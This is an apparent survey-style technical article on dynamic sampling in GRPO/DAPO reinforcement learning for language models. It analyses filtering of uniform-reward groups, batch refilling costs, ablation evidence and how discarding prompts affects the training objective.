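GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so a trivial difference between them can replace a zero update with a full-sized one, as in Lee and colleagues' account of length penalties. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group of N answers in which all the rewards are equal except one, which is lower by an arbitrarily small amount. That answer's advantage is −√(N − 1), and each of the others gets 1/√(N − 1). If eleven programs score 0.900 and one scores 0.899, the advantages are +0.30 and −3.32. GRPO then pushes down the lowest-scoring program more than three times as hard as it would push down a completely wrong answer in a group that is half correct.

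The same thing can happen if the software subtracts a KL penalty from each reward before normalising the group, because the penalties differ slightly even when all the answers are correct. Some programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this prevents the problem only when the differences are about as small as the constant. *ViRA* instead divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which keeps small differences small. A filter that discards only groups with exactly equal rewards would keep the group with the 0.899 reward.

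## How does dynamic sampling work?

Before each update, dynamic sampling replaces groups of answers that all got the same reward with groups whose rewards differ, so the policy can learn from every prompt in the batch. It is called dynamic because the number of answers needed to fill the batch varies from step to step. *DAPO* introduced the method under that name in March 2025, and later systems copy or modify its version.

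### The procedure step by step

*DAPO* sets out the procedure in pseudocode. In each step, the software does the following:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Save the current policy as the "old" policy, which the importance ratios will need later.
3. Sample G answers to each prompt from the old policy.
4. Score every answer.
5. Discard each group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and add the other groups to a buffer.
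6. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, go back and draw new prompts.
7. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages within each group and update the policy on the buffer.

If k is the number of correct answers in a group, the rule for keeping the group is 0 < k < G.

The policy doesn't change while the buffer fills, so all the groups come from the same policy however many rounds it takes. The filter doesn't change the advantages in mixed groups, because they depend only on each group's own rewards. But it does change the average gradient, which no longer includes the many zeros from groups whose answers all got the same reward.

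The pseudocode has no line that empties the buffer after an update or handles the surplus when the last round of sampling produces more groups than the batch needs, so the programmer has to decide how to do both. Saving the surplus for the next step would reduce sampling, but those answers would then come from an older policy. Going back for more prompts also uses up one pass of the outer loop, so if the code followed the pseudocode exactly, a run of 1,000 steps would update the policy on fewer than 1,000 batches.

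The rule depends only on the number of correct answers, not on the total reward, which in *DAPO* also includes a penalty for long answers. The penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are correct, but one has 18,432 tokens and loses half a point. The rule 0 < k < G discards this group. A rule that compared total rewards would keep it, and GRPO would give the long answer an advantage of −3.87 even though it is correct.

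### Filling a batch of 512 prompts

*DAPO* uses 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, so the policy writes 8,192 answers in the first round. If 40% of groups are uniform, about 307 mixed groups go into the buffer, 205 short of the 512 needed. A second round of 512 new prompts adds about 307 more, for a total of about 614. The software trains on 512 of these groups and has about 102 left over.

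The policy has now generated 16,384 answers, but the update doesn't use half of them. About 6,550 were in uniform groups, and about 1,640 were in mixed groups that arrived after the batch was full. If the software could draw prompts one at a time and stop as soon as the buffer filled, it would need 512/0.6 ≈ 853 prompts on average, or about 13,650 answers.

At this rate, two rounds are almost always enough, because the number of mixed groups in 1,024 prompts typically varies by about 16 either way. If half the groups were uniform, two rounds would give 512 mixed groups on average, and nearly half of steps would need a third round.

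Dynamic sampling also gets through the training set in fewer steps. *DAPO*'s set has about 17,000 prompts, enough for 33 steps with one round of 512 prompts per step. With two rounds per step, one pass through the set takes about 17 steps.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training down. In a system that finishes sampling before it starts training, a few very long answers usually determine how long sampling takes, and the GPUs that have finished their shorter answers sit partly idle. This argument applies to answers sampled at the same time, but in the example the second round can't begin until the software has scored the first, so training has to wait for the slowest answer in each round. Drawing more prompts at the start avoids the second wait, if the GPUs have room for the extra answers.

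### Earlier filters

Two projects from January 2025 had already steered training away from prompts that were too easy or too hard.

The first was PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* as a way to reward individual tokens as well as whole answers. The software samples four answers to each prompt and drops prompts whose accuracy falls outside a set range. On the project's code page, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 (PRIME, 2025). With four answers to a maths problem, the accuracy can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the filter keeps exactly the groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, as *DAPO*'s does. With 16 answers, the same range would also exclude groups with one to three correct answers, or with one to three wrong ones.

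In PRIME, the filter also serves to balance the data for the reward model, which learns alongside the policy from answers labelled right or wrong. Dropping groups whose answers are all right or all wrong keeps the two labels closer to equal in number. The pseudocode has no step that replaces the dropped prompts before the updates, so if 40% of a batch of 256 prompts failed the filter, about 154 would remain. *DAPO* refills the batch to keep the number constant.

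Cui, Yuan and colleagues tested the filter in runs that used only right-or-wrong rewards, and found that it made the training reward much steadier. But if the reward curve averages only the prompts that passed the filter, it would look smoother even if the learning were no steadier, because the groups averaging 0 and 1 are missing.

The other project, Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5, intervened earlier, when choosing prompts. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with easier problems and moved on to harder ones. They also recorded the policy's success rate on each problem and sampled problems in proportion to 1 minus that rate, so a problem the policy solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one it solves 90% of the time.

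This weighting makes all-correct groups rarer, but it gives the most weight to problems that the policy never solves. Under GRPO, those problems produce only all-wrong groups, and the method does not remove them afterwards. Filtering after sampling requires extra sampling, which choosing prompts by past success avoids, but it uses the current policy's actual results.

### What DAPO's ablation shows

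*DAPO* adds its techniques to plain GRPO one at a time and reports accuracy on AIME 2024 after each addition. All runs start from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignoring truncated answers | 36% | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for long answers | 41% | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | +8 |

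Each number in the last column depends on what was already in the recipe when the technique was added, so the largest number, for dynamic sampling, doesn't show that it is the most effective technique. Suppose two techniques each raise the score from 30% to 36% on their own and to 38% together. Whichever is added first appears to add six points, and the other appears to add two.

Because dynamic sampling was added last, the bottom two rows of the table compare the full recipe with and without it, so they estimate what a team would lose by leaving it out. The table has no such comparison for Clip-Higher or the length penalty, and removing one of those might lower the score just as much. The table also doesn't show what dynamic sampling would add to plain GRPO. Some of the eight points may depend on the other techniques. For instance, Clip-Higher keeps the answers to a prompt more varied, which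 could leave more groups with mixed rewards for dynamic sampling to use.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. Eight points on a 30-problem test is 2.4 problems, and the table gives one score per recipe, with no measure of variation between runs. It also doesn't list how many steps or sampled answers each score took. The 50% is *DAPO*'s headline result, so that run may have lasted longer than the others. Even with the same number of updates, it would have used more sampled answers.

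*DAPO* separately compares training with and without dynamic sampling on a baseline recipe. The run with dynamic sampling sampled more answers but needed fewer steps, and it reached the same performance sooner. *DAPO* reports that total training time did not change much. This is one comparison on one system, and the tradeoff between extra sampling and fewer steps would depend on the share of uniform groups and the time each extra round takes.

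The better-known claim that *DAPO* beat DeepSeek's result with half the training steps is about the whole recipe, not just dynamic sampling. Those steps are model updates, so they don't include the computation used to generate answers that dynamic sampling discards.

### Trying the same prompt again

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists the language model OLMo 3 and the method MAGIC among later work that also filters out groups with zero advantage. Other teams have changed what happens to a prompt when its answers all get the same reward.

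Drawing a new prompt makes sense when prompts are plentiful, but it tends to remove the hardest ones. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Good training theorems are scarce, and the policy fails most attempts at the hard ones. If every proof in a group is wrong, they sample another group for the same theorem. They stop when a group contains at least one correct proof or when they reach a limit, such as three.

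If the policy proves a theorem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a correct proof, and three groups together have a 38% chance. The software trains only on the last group it sampled. If that group contains a correct proof and an earlier group didn't, the software makes several extra updates on the last group, because Yan and colleagues expect the policy to learn most from problems it can only just solve.

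Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solves 25 of the 644 university competition problems in PutnamBench. After training with ordinary GRPO, on the mix of easy and hard theorems that suited GRPO best, it solved 27. After training with GDEPO, it solved 46. Besides resampling, GDEPO changes the formula for the advantages so that groups with only wrong proofs still give an update. In the ablation, resampling improved results on all three benchmarks, and most on the harder ones. However, resampling requires generating more proofs, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

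An all-correct group, unlike an all-incorrect one, doesn't trigger another round, because the policy can already prove the theorem and has little left to learn about it from the verifier.

### Dropping easy prompts and keeping hard ones

*SRPO* (2025), from the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes the same distinction without resampling. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths and code, with 256 prompts per step and 32 answers per prompt, and found that in nearly half the groups, every answer got the same reward. Their software records the results during each *epoch*, a full pass through the training set, and then removes every prompt whose answers were all correct. It keeps prompts with mixed results, and also those whose answers were all wrong, because the policy may become able to solve them as it improves.

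*SRPO* states that the prompts it keeps all have varied rewards and so give a useful gradient. This is incorrect for a group whose answers are all wrong if the reward is a plain 0/1, and Wang and colleagues rightly note that such a group has zero advantage. But the actual reward adds 0.2 for putting the answer in the required format, so the rewards in an all-wrong group can differ. The policy would then learn about the format but nothing about how to solve the problem.

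The software rarely drops a prompt too early because 32 answers make a strict test. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, there is a 3% chance that all 32 answers are correct, compared with 72% if it solves the prompt 99% of the time. But the method as described has no step for bringing back a dropped prompt if the policy later gets worse at it.

The method needs no extra rounds, and *SRPO* claims that it is significantly more efficient than dynamic sampling, but the evidence doesn't test that claim directly. The team's two-stage recipe scored 44.3% on AIME 2024 without the filter, and the full recipe scored 50.0%. The filter may therefore help, although the runs may also have differed in length. The full recipe's score is about the same as that of *DAPO*, which used different data and settings. The filter also does nothing until the first epoch ends, and all-wrong groups continue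 to take up places in the batch.

### Ties and near-ties

With graded rewards, counting correct answers isn't enough, so the software usually computes the standard deviation of a group's rewards and keeps the group if the result is above a threshold. NeMo RL, NVIDIA's open training software, uses a threshold of zero, according to NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*.

Testing whether the standard deviation is exactly zero can fail because of rounding. Suppose all 16 answers get a reward of 0.7, but the computed mean is off by about 0.00000006, the gap between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.7. The computed standard deviation is then also about 0.00000006 instead of zero. Many programs add a constant to the standard deviation, often 0.00000001, but this is too small to help. Every answer would get the same advantage, either about 0.86 or about -0.86, when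 it should get zero.

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, avoid this by requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.000001. They trained Gemma 4 31B to answer questions by writing database queries. A threshold this small removes groups whose rewards differ only by rounding error, but it keeps near-ties. In the earlier example of eleven programs scoring 0.900 and one scoring 0.899, the standard deviation is about 0.0003, so the group would pass.

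A higher threshold would exclude that group, but the right value depends on the task. Suppose the reward is the share of 20 tests that a program passes, and one program in a group of 16 fails one more test than each of the others. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.012, so a threshold of 0.01 keeps the group and one of 0.02 drops it. Either could be right, depending on whether the extra failed test checks something important.

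The effect of the filter also depends on which reward it tests. Kakkar and colleagues combine a reward for returning the correct data with smaller rewards, such as those for identifying the right tables and columns. They present the smaller rewards as a source of signal when every query in a group is right or every one is wrong. But as they describe it, their filter checks only whether each query returned the correct data, so it would discard the groups in which the smaller rewards were supposed to help.

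### When there are too few mixed groups

*DAPO*'s pseudocode doesn't limit how many consecutive rounds can fail to fill the buffer. If the policy fails almost every prompt, or has mastered almost every one, the software could keep sampling for a very long time without making an update. Practical implementations therefore limit the number of rounds.

In NeMo RL, the *batch multiplier* sets how many prompts the software draws each round, as a multiple of the number it needs. The default is 1, and NVIDIA's example uses 3, which means drawing 1,536 prompts for a batch of 512. If 40% of those prompts had answers that all got the same reward, one round would leave about 922 usable prompts, and the software would discard about 410 of them because the batch was full. NVIDIA suggests lowering the multiplier if one round is always enough and the surplus is often more than half the batch. In this case,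 a multiplier of 1.75 would still fill the batch in one round about 96% of the time.

The second setting caps the number of rounds, at 10 in the example. If the batch still isn't full after the last round, the program stops with an error. At the example's settings, this happens only if fewer than 3.3% of the groups are mixed after the policy has answered 15,360 prompts, nearly as many as *DAPO*'s whole training set. With these settings, the smallest Qwen3.5 model in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' programming runs would have triggered the error, because 98% of its groups were uniform.

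NVIDIA recommends responding to this error by changing the number of prompts per step or answers per prompt, or by reconsidering the difficulty of the data. Sampling more answers per prompt should help, because the answers in a larger group are less likely to all get the same reward. Changing the number of prompts per step should make little difference, because the number of prompts drawn and the number needed change in the same proportion. Late in a run, the error may mean that the model has little left to learn from the training set, in which case it is reasonable to stop training.

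Kakkar and colleagues let the run continue instead. Their software draws 12 times as many prompts as it needs and samples 16 answers to each in a single round. It keeps as many mixed groups as the batch has room for. If fewer than about 8% of the groups are mixed, some places stay empty and get zero weight in the update. The run never waits for a second round of sampling, but even with a full batch, the update uses only one in 12 of the groups sampled.

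Giving empty places zero weight keeps the batch the same shape on every GPU, but it brings back some of the noise that dynamic sampling is meant to remove. An engineer who doesn't track the number of empty places might not notice this, but would notice an error.

NVIDIA advises users to monitor the average training reward of the mixed groups, but with 16 answers per prompt and 0/1 rewards, that average always lies between 0.06 and 0.94. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, the prompt drops out of the average, so the average can stay flat while the policy improves. The average over all sampled groups, before filtering, better measures progress on the training prompts.

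## Does dynamic sampling make training more stable or more accurate?

Supporters of dynamic sampling claim that it prevents collapse, helps a run reach a given score sooner, and raises the final score. Each claim needs its own evidence. *DAPO*'s eight-point gain, for example, is a gain in final score and doesn't show that dynamic sampling prevents collapse.

The experiments also differ in what they do after discarding groups. Some refill the batch by sampling new prompts, as *DAPO* does, while others train only on the remaining groups, which takes no extra sampling.

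### Runs that collapsed without a filter

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training that collapsed without dynamic sampling and stayed stable with it. The model was SDAR-8B, a diffusion language model, which can fill in several masked tokens at once instead of writing one token at a time. The reward had one part for correctness and another for speed, measured as tokens filled in per pass. Each batch had 128 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt.

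On GSM8K, the run without dynamic sampling learned more slowly, levelled off at a lower reward and then collapsed. At its best point, it reached 87.2% accuracy and filled in 5.27 tokens per pass, compared with 90.3% and 5.58 for the run with dynamic sampling. The model scored 88.9% before training. These results come from one training curve per setting.

Unlike *DAPO*'s filter, the filter in this experiment can keep an all-correct group, because it keeps any group with at least one correct answer and enough variation in speed. It always removes all-wrong groups, but the 32 answers in such a group can still get different rewards if some are faster than others. Hu and colleagues normalise the rewards for correctness and speed separately, so without the filter the fastest wrong answers would get full-sized positive advantages and the policy would learn to be wrong quickly. They mention this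 risk. The filter may therefore have prevented collapse by removing a harmful signal, whereas an all-wrong group with a plain 0/1 reward gives no signal.

Two papers on agents that take several actions per task also link filtering to stability. *RAGEN* (2025) found that discarding data with little variation in reward delayed or prevented collapse. With PPO, collapse largely disappeared when the filter removed more than half of the data. The full method reduced collapse in all four tasks, but it also dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit, so that result doesn't show the effect of the filter alone.

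In RAGEN-2, the follow-up, Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until their variances add up to a set share of the batch's total, such as 90%. They discard the rest without drawing replacements. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 17. The first three add up to 15, just short of the 15.3 needed to reach 90%, so the filter keeps four prompts and discards the other four, even though their rewards also vary.

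The filter was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using Qwen2.5-3B with eight prompts per step and 16 attempts at each. It kept 3.2 of the eight prompts on average. In a further experiment, the prompts were sorted by reward variance and four models were trained, each on a different quarter. The success rates were 21.1% for the quarter with the highest variance and 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% for the next three quarters in descending order of variance. A model trained on every prompt reached 12.9%.

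Training on a quarter of the prompts worked better than training on all of them. If the low-variance prompts simply provided no learning signal, including them shouldn't have hurt this much. The KL and entropy terms still act on those prompts, which may explain the damage. *DAPO* uses neither term, so groups whose answers all get the same reward can't harm its training in this way.

### Separating the filter from other causes

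Gu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, compared the effects of filtering and changing the importance ratio. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine, using a separate ratio for each token in some runs and GSPO's single ratio for the whole answer in others. The filter followed *DAPO*'s rule and refilled the batch. The table gives average accuracy over seven question-answering tests.

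| Importance ratio | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 38%, collapsed | 41%, collapsed |
| One per answer | 31%, stable but levelled off early | 53%, stable |

In these runs, the filter affected the score but not whether training collapsed. Both runs with token-level ratios collapsed early, and both with whole-answer ratios were stable. The bottom row isolates the filter's effect better than the top row, where the filtered run used *DAPO* and the other used GRPO, which also differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues give one score for each setting, and the filtered runs sampled more answers per update.

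*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 256 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. When correct answers were rare, training became unstable and entropy rose sharply. Leaving uniform groups out of the KL and entropy terms, as well as the reward term, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Could uniform groups cause a collapse?

Under GRPO without KL or entropy terms, a group whose answers all get the same reward contributes no gradient, so it can't directly make the policy worse. If every group in every batch were like this, training would stall and the policy would stay about as good as it was.

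Uniform groups could still harm training indirectly, because they make each update noisier and Adam doesn't shorten the steps to compensate. Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments suggest that noisy updates can contribute to collapse, and refilling the batch would reduce this noise. An experiment could test this idea by comparing dynamic sampling with a run whose learning rate is lowered whenever mixed groups become scarce. If both prevented collapse, noise would be a likely cause.

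Training can also collapse without this problem. The REINFORCE runs in the VeXact experiments calculated advantages across the whole batch, so a group whose answers all got the same reward could still contribute to the update. The run with mismatched probabilities degraded anyway. Ma and colleagues also saw collapses in runs that already discarded such groups.

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* proposes a mechanism that doesn't involve uniform groups. Numerical mismatch and token-level clipping both change how much individual tokens count in the update. In effect, this adds an unintended term to the objective, which for mismatch is roughly

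Σ Cov( X, 1/w )

where X is a token's normal contribution to the objective and w is its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the sampling software. X is proportional to the advantage, so every token in a uniform group has X = 0 and adds nothing to this term. Discarding the group therefore can't remove the distortion.

The paper tested part of this account on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. Adding truncated importance weights improved validation accuracy and slowed the growth of the mismatch but didn't stop it, so the mismatch probably has other causes too. The experiment still shows that correcting token weights can help without changing how the software selects prompts.

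### Fewer updates can still mean more sampling

Bay and Yearick compared learning speeds in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and no language model. Each prompt has one adjustable number that determines its success rate, and the starting rates come from Big-Math. They trained for 150 steps with groups of eight, using three methods: GRPO, a version of it that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and a version that resamples groups whose answers all get the same reward.

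GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. Resampling was the fastest per step, but it used 3.5 times as many answers. Because the simulation trains on all 6,000 prompts at every step, it apparently retries the same prompt when a group is uniform, whereas *DAPO* draws a new one. The simulation also gives each prompt its own number, so learning to solve one prompt can't help or hurt another.

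A learning curve that plots the score against the number of updates doesn't show this extra sampling. When resampling generates 3.5 times as many answers per step, 150 steps use as many answers as 525 ordinary steps. To match GRPO's efficiency per answer, resampling would have to reach in about 43 steps the score that GRPO reaches in 150.

Resampling probably doesn't extract more signal per answer on average. Suppose a fraction m of groups are mixed, and the average gradient from a mixed group is g. Ordinary training gets m·g per sampled group, because the other groups contribute zero. Dynamic sampling gets g from each group it trains on, but it must sample an average of 1/m groups to find each one, so it also gets m·g per sampled group. If the software discards surplus mixed groups, dynamic sampling gets slightly less.

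Dynamic sampling concentrates the signal into fewer, less noisy updates, but this doesn't necessarily give it an advantage over ordinary training with the same number of answers. In the earlier example with 287 mixed groups out of 512, the useful part of a noisy Adam step was about 75% as large as with a full batch. Ordinary training takes 1.78 steps for every step of dynamic sampling, so its total useful movement is 1.34 times as large. Its random movement from noise is also larger by a factor of √1.78, or 1.34. By this rough calculation, ordinary training behaves much like dynamic sampling with a learning rate one-third higher.

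To compare efficiency fairly, researchers would therefore tune the learning rate for each method and plot the score against the number of sampled answers or the total computing time.

Dynamic sampling can save time when updates are slow or when GPUs would otherwise sit idle. *DAPO* reports that it reduced the number of training steps but changed total training time little. If a method makes each step take 25% longer, it has to cut the number of steps by 20% to keep total training time the same.

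#### Filtering without extra sampling

RAGEN-2's filter avoids the cost of extra sampling, and it also shortens training because the software computes updates for fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 128 attempts per step on Sokoban and varied how they divided those attempts among prompts:

| Prompts × attempts per prompt | Success without filter | Success with filter | Seconds per step, without and with filter |
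|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | Not possible | 90 |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 92, 65 |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% | 90, 53 |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% | 89, 66 |

The filter cut the time per step by 26–41%. It also raised the success rate in all three settings where the software could use it. The filter can't be used with only one attempt per prompt, because there is no variance to measure.

In these results, the gain from filtering also depends on what it is compared with. With eight prompts and 16 attempts per prompt, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%. But spreading the same number of attempts over 128 prompts, one each, also gave 23.6% without filtering. Some of the gain from filtering may therefore come from compensating for an inefficient split of attempts across prompts. GRPO couldn't use one attempt per prompt, because a lone answer's reward always equals its group's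 average, so its advantage is always zero.

### Evidence on final scores

The largest experiment on final scores is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths with 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. Prompts whose answers all got the same reward were left out of the average but not replaced. In runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, this filter raised the estimated ceiling on accuracy.

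The benefit was less clear in longer runs. The study combined its best settings into one recipe, then removed each setting in turn and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Putting uniform groups back into the average left the estimated ceiling within 0.02 of the full recipe's on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference the study treats as noise based on three repeated runs. The full recipe also stops using prompts once their success rate reaches 90%, so the filter may have had fewer all-correct groups to remove.

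Dropping uniform groups should have only a small effect here, because it mainly changes the number the software divides by, and Adam largely cancels that out. The filter still matters when the share of uniform groups varies from step to step, because it stops batches with many uniform groups from producing smaller gradients.

The study didn't test dynamic sampling, on the grounds that its effect is similar to that of a larger batch. In the study's other experiments, models trained with larger batches improved more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score, so dynamic sampling might raise the final score for the same reason. If so, a team could get much of the benefit by using a larger batch instead.

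In the earlier example of filling a batch, dynamic sampling used 512 of the about 614 mixed groups it found among 1,024 prompts. An ordinary batch of 1,024 prompts requires the same amount of sampling and lets the policy learn from all of those mixed groups. The advantage of dynamic sampling is that it keeps the number of mixed groups per update constant as the policy improves. An experiment with equal sampling budgets would show whether this advantage justifies discarding the surplus groups.

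*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) tested dynamic sampling and found no gain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on four tests after ordinary GRPO and 70.6% with dynamic sampling. The largest change was on one test, where accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.1%, while the other three scores changed by at most 0.6 points. The paper used ordinary GRPO for its larger models because GRPO had done better in this comparison. An average difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that dynamic sampling hurts, but the comparison showed nothing like *DAPO*'s eight-point gain.

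*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) trained models on open-ended tasks and found modest gains from filtering. Its filter, based on how much the probabilities of selected tokens varied between rollouts, raised the win rate against the base model from 57.8% to 59.8% on text revision and from 54.2% to 55.7% on medical questions. This isn't a direct test of *DAPO*'s rule, because the scores are continuous and the filter removes groups with little variation as well as exact ties.

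*Olmo 3* (2025) removes groups whose answers all get the same reward and draws replacements to keep the batch size constant. Its recipe also includes Clip-Higher, truncated importance sampling and other changes to GRPO. The resulting model is strong, so dynamic sampling is compatible with good results, but this doesn't show how much it contributed to them.

#### Which tasks gained from filtering by variance

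RAGEN-2 has the widest set of comparisons, although its filter removes other groups as well as uniform ones. Across 40 combinations of task, algorithm, model and type of input, filtering raised the best success rate during training in 30, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in eight. With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, but made no difference on Countdown, an arithmetic game, where the model was already at 97.9%. With GRPO, filtering lowered success on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, from 70.9% to 67.9%.

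Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The paper's other tests of what appears to be the same PPO setting on Sokoban give 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it, so the size of the benefit varies by several points. The paper also gives an average gain of 3.7 points for GRPO, but the gains on the four tasks average 2.4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when some prompts have much higher reward variance than others. They measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by the mean of those variances. In two Sokoban settings, the ratios were 1.29 and 1.16, and filtering improved success by 4.6 and 3.2 points. In a FrozenLake setting, the ratio was 0.33, and success fell by 5.0 points with filtering. If all the prompts have similar variance, the filter discards useful data with little reason to prefer the prompts it keeps. Three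 settings are too few to establish a reliable threshold for the ratio.

High variance in rewards also doesn't always mean that the model can learn from a prompt. On FrozenLake, the filter helped when up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80–100% randomness, where differences in reward come mostly from luck. *DAPO*'s rule has the same weakness, since one lucky success turns a uniform group into a mixed one.

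### Lian's results and the proposed explanation

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) got better results with dynamic sampling turned off. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with eight answers per prompt on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also increased the computing time per step by more than 25%.

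Dynamic sampling did worse when the runs were compared by step, even though it gets extra answers at each step, which should give it an advantage. This makes the result stronger evidence against the claim that dynamic sampling speeds up learning. However, the evidence covers only one small model and one training task, with a single curve for each setting.

Lian also tested the trained models on four general benchmarks, where *DAPO* without dynamic sampling scored highest. On GSM8K, for example, it reached 53.3%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% before training. The benchmark table has no row for *DAPO* with dynamic sampling, so it doesn't show whether turning dynamic sampling off improved performance on tasks other than Countdown. The evidence against dynamic sampling therefore comes from the Countdown training curves.

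*DAPO* keeps or discards each group of answers as a whole. If seven of eight answers are correct, it keeps all eight, with the same advantages they would get without dynamic sampling. This conflicts with the proposed explanation that dynamic sampling can remove the correct answers from a group and leave only inferior ones to compare. In that case, an inferior answer that is slightly better than the rest would get a positive advantage, and training would make it more likely.

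Even if the software did remove all the correct answers, a 0/1 reward would give every remaining answer zero, so none would get a positive advantage. If the reward also gave partial credit for formatting, a well-formatted wrong answer could score higher than the others and get a positive advantage. But this would also happen in all-wrong groups when dynamic sampling is off, and a filter that counts correct answers would remove those groups.

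Lian also points out that the run with dynamic sampling reached a higher training objective but lower accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the objective was misaligned with the task. But the objective may be higher simply because dynamic sampling removes uniform groups. These groups contribute zero to the objective, so removing them raises a positive average even if the policy hasn't improved any further on the remaining groups.

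The measured result could still be real, even though the explanation doesn't fit *DAPO*'s procedure. Dynamic sampling goes through the training prompts faster, so it may repeat them more often and overfit. Training with and without dynamic sampling may also require different learning rates. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each version would show whether the difference persists.

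## Does discarding prompts change what the model learns?

Dynamic sampling discards groups from very easy and very hard prompts much more often than groups from other prompts. In *DAPO*'s version, this makes the expected update larger without changing its direction, so on average it doesn't steer the policy toward problems of medium difficulty. But several variants do change what the policy learns.

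Let g be the reward part of the update from one randomly drawn prompt, and let m be the probability that the prompt's group is mixed. A uniform group contributes zero, so

E[g] = m · E[g | mixed] + (1 − m) · 0

and therefore

E[g | mixed] = E[g] / m

In ordinary GRPO, the expected batch average is E[g], where g is the gradient from one prompt's group of answers. With dynamic sampling that draws fresh prompts, it is E[g | mixed], which points in the same direction but is 1/m times as long, where m is the probability that a group has mixed rewards. If 40% of groups are uniform, the expected update is 1.67 times as long. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Prompts Live on an Arc* for a batch that takes a random number of draws to fill, and conclude that dynamic sampling gives a larger step toward the same objective.

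The result applies to the average gradient before the optimiser processes it. Adam's updates depend on the gradient's noise as well as its average, so discarding prompts can still lead to somewhat different weights. *DAPO* also divides the loss by the number of tokens in the batch, which varies with the groups it keeps, so the result is only approximate for that method.

### Two prompts, two ways of resampling

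Suppose the training set has only two prompts, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.95, and the policy writes eight answers to each. The group of answers is mixed 99.2% of the time for the p = 0.5 prompt and 33.7% of the time for the p = 0.95 prompt. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, the average update per sampled group equals the average standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.464 for the p = 0.5 prompt and 0.117 for the p = 0.95 prompt.

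| Method | p = 0.95 prompt's share of the batch | Its share of the expected update | Answers sampled per group in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 50% | 20% | 8 |
| Replace a uniform group with a newly drawn prompt | 25% | 20% | 12 |
| Resample the same prompt until its group is mixed | 50% | 43% | 16 |

Drawing a new prompt halves the easier prompt's share of the batch but leaves its share of the update at 20%, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to the update.

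Resampling the same prompt does change the objective. Every prompt ends up with a mixed group, so its expected update is divided by its chance of getting a mixed group on a single try. This multiplies the update by 2.97 for the p = 0.95 prompt and by 1.01 for the other. When p is very small, the chance of a mixed group is about G · p, so the prompt's weight is roughly proportional to 1/p. Maximising the average of log p would weight hard prompts the same way. Resampling boosts very easy prompts just as much, unless it retries only all-wrong groups, as Yan and colleagues' theorem-proving method does.

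### Does DAPO favour medium-difficulty prompts?

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty, because the filter discards most hard and easy prompts. Its method keeps sampling answers to a prompt until enough are correct or, in another version, until there are enough of both correct and wrong answers.

They are right about the batch, as the example shows, but plain GRPO has the same bias in its updates because its groups are small. The p = 0.95 prompt provides 20% of the expected update with eight answers per prompt, but would provide 30% with very large groups. Discarding uniform groups doesn't make this bias worse. Both GRPO and *DAPO* do favour prompts of medium difficulty compared with resampling the same prompt.

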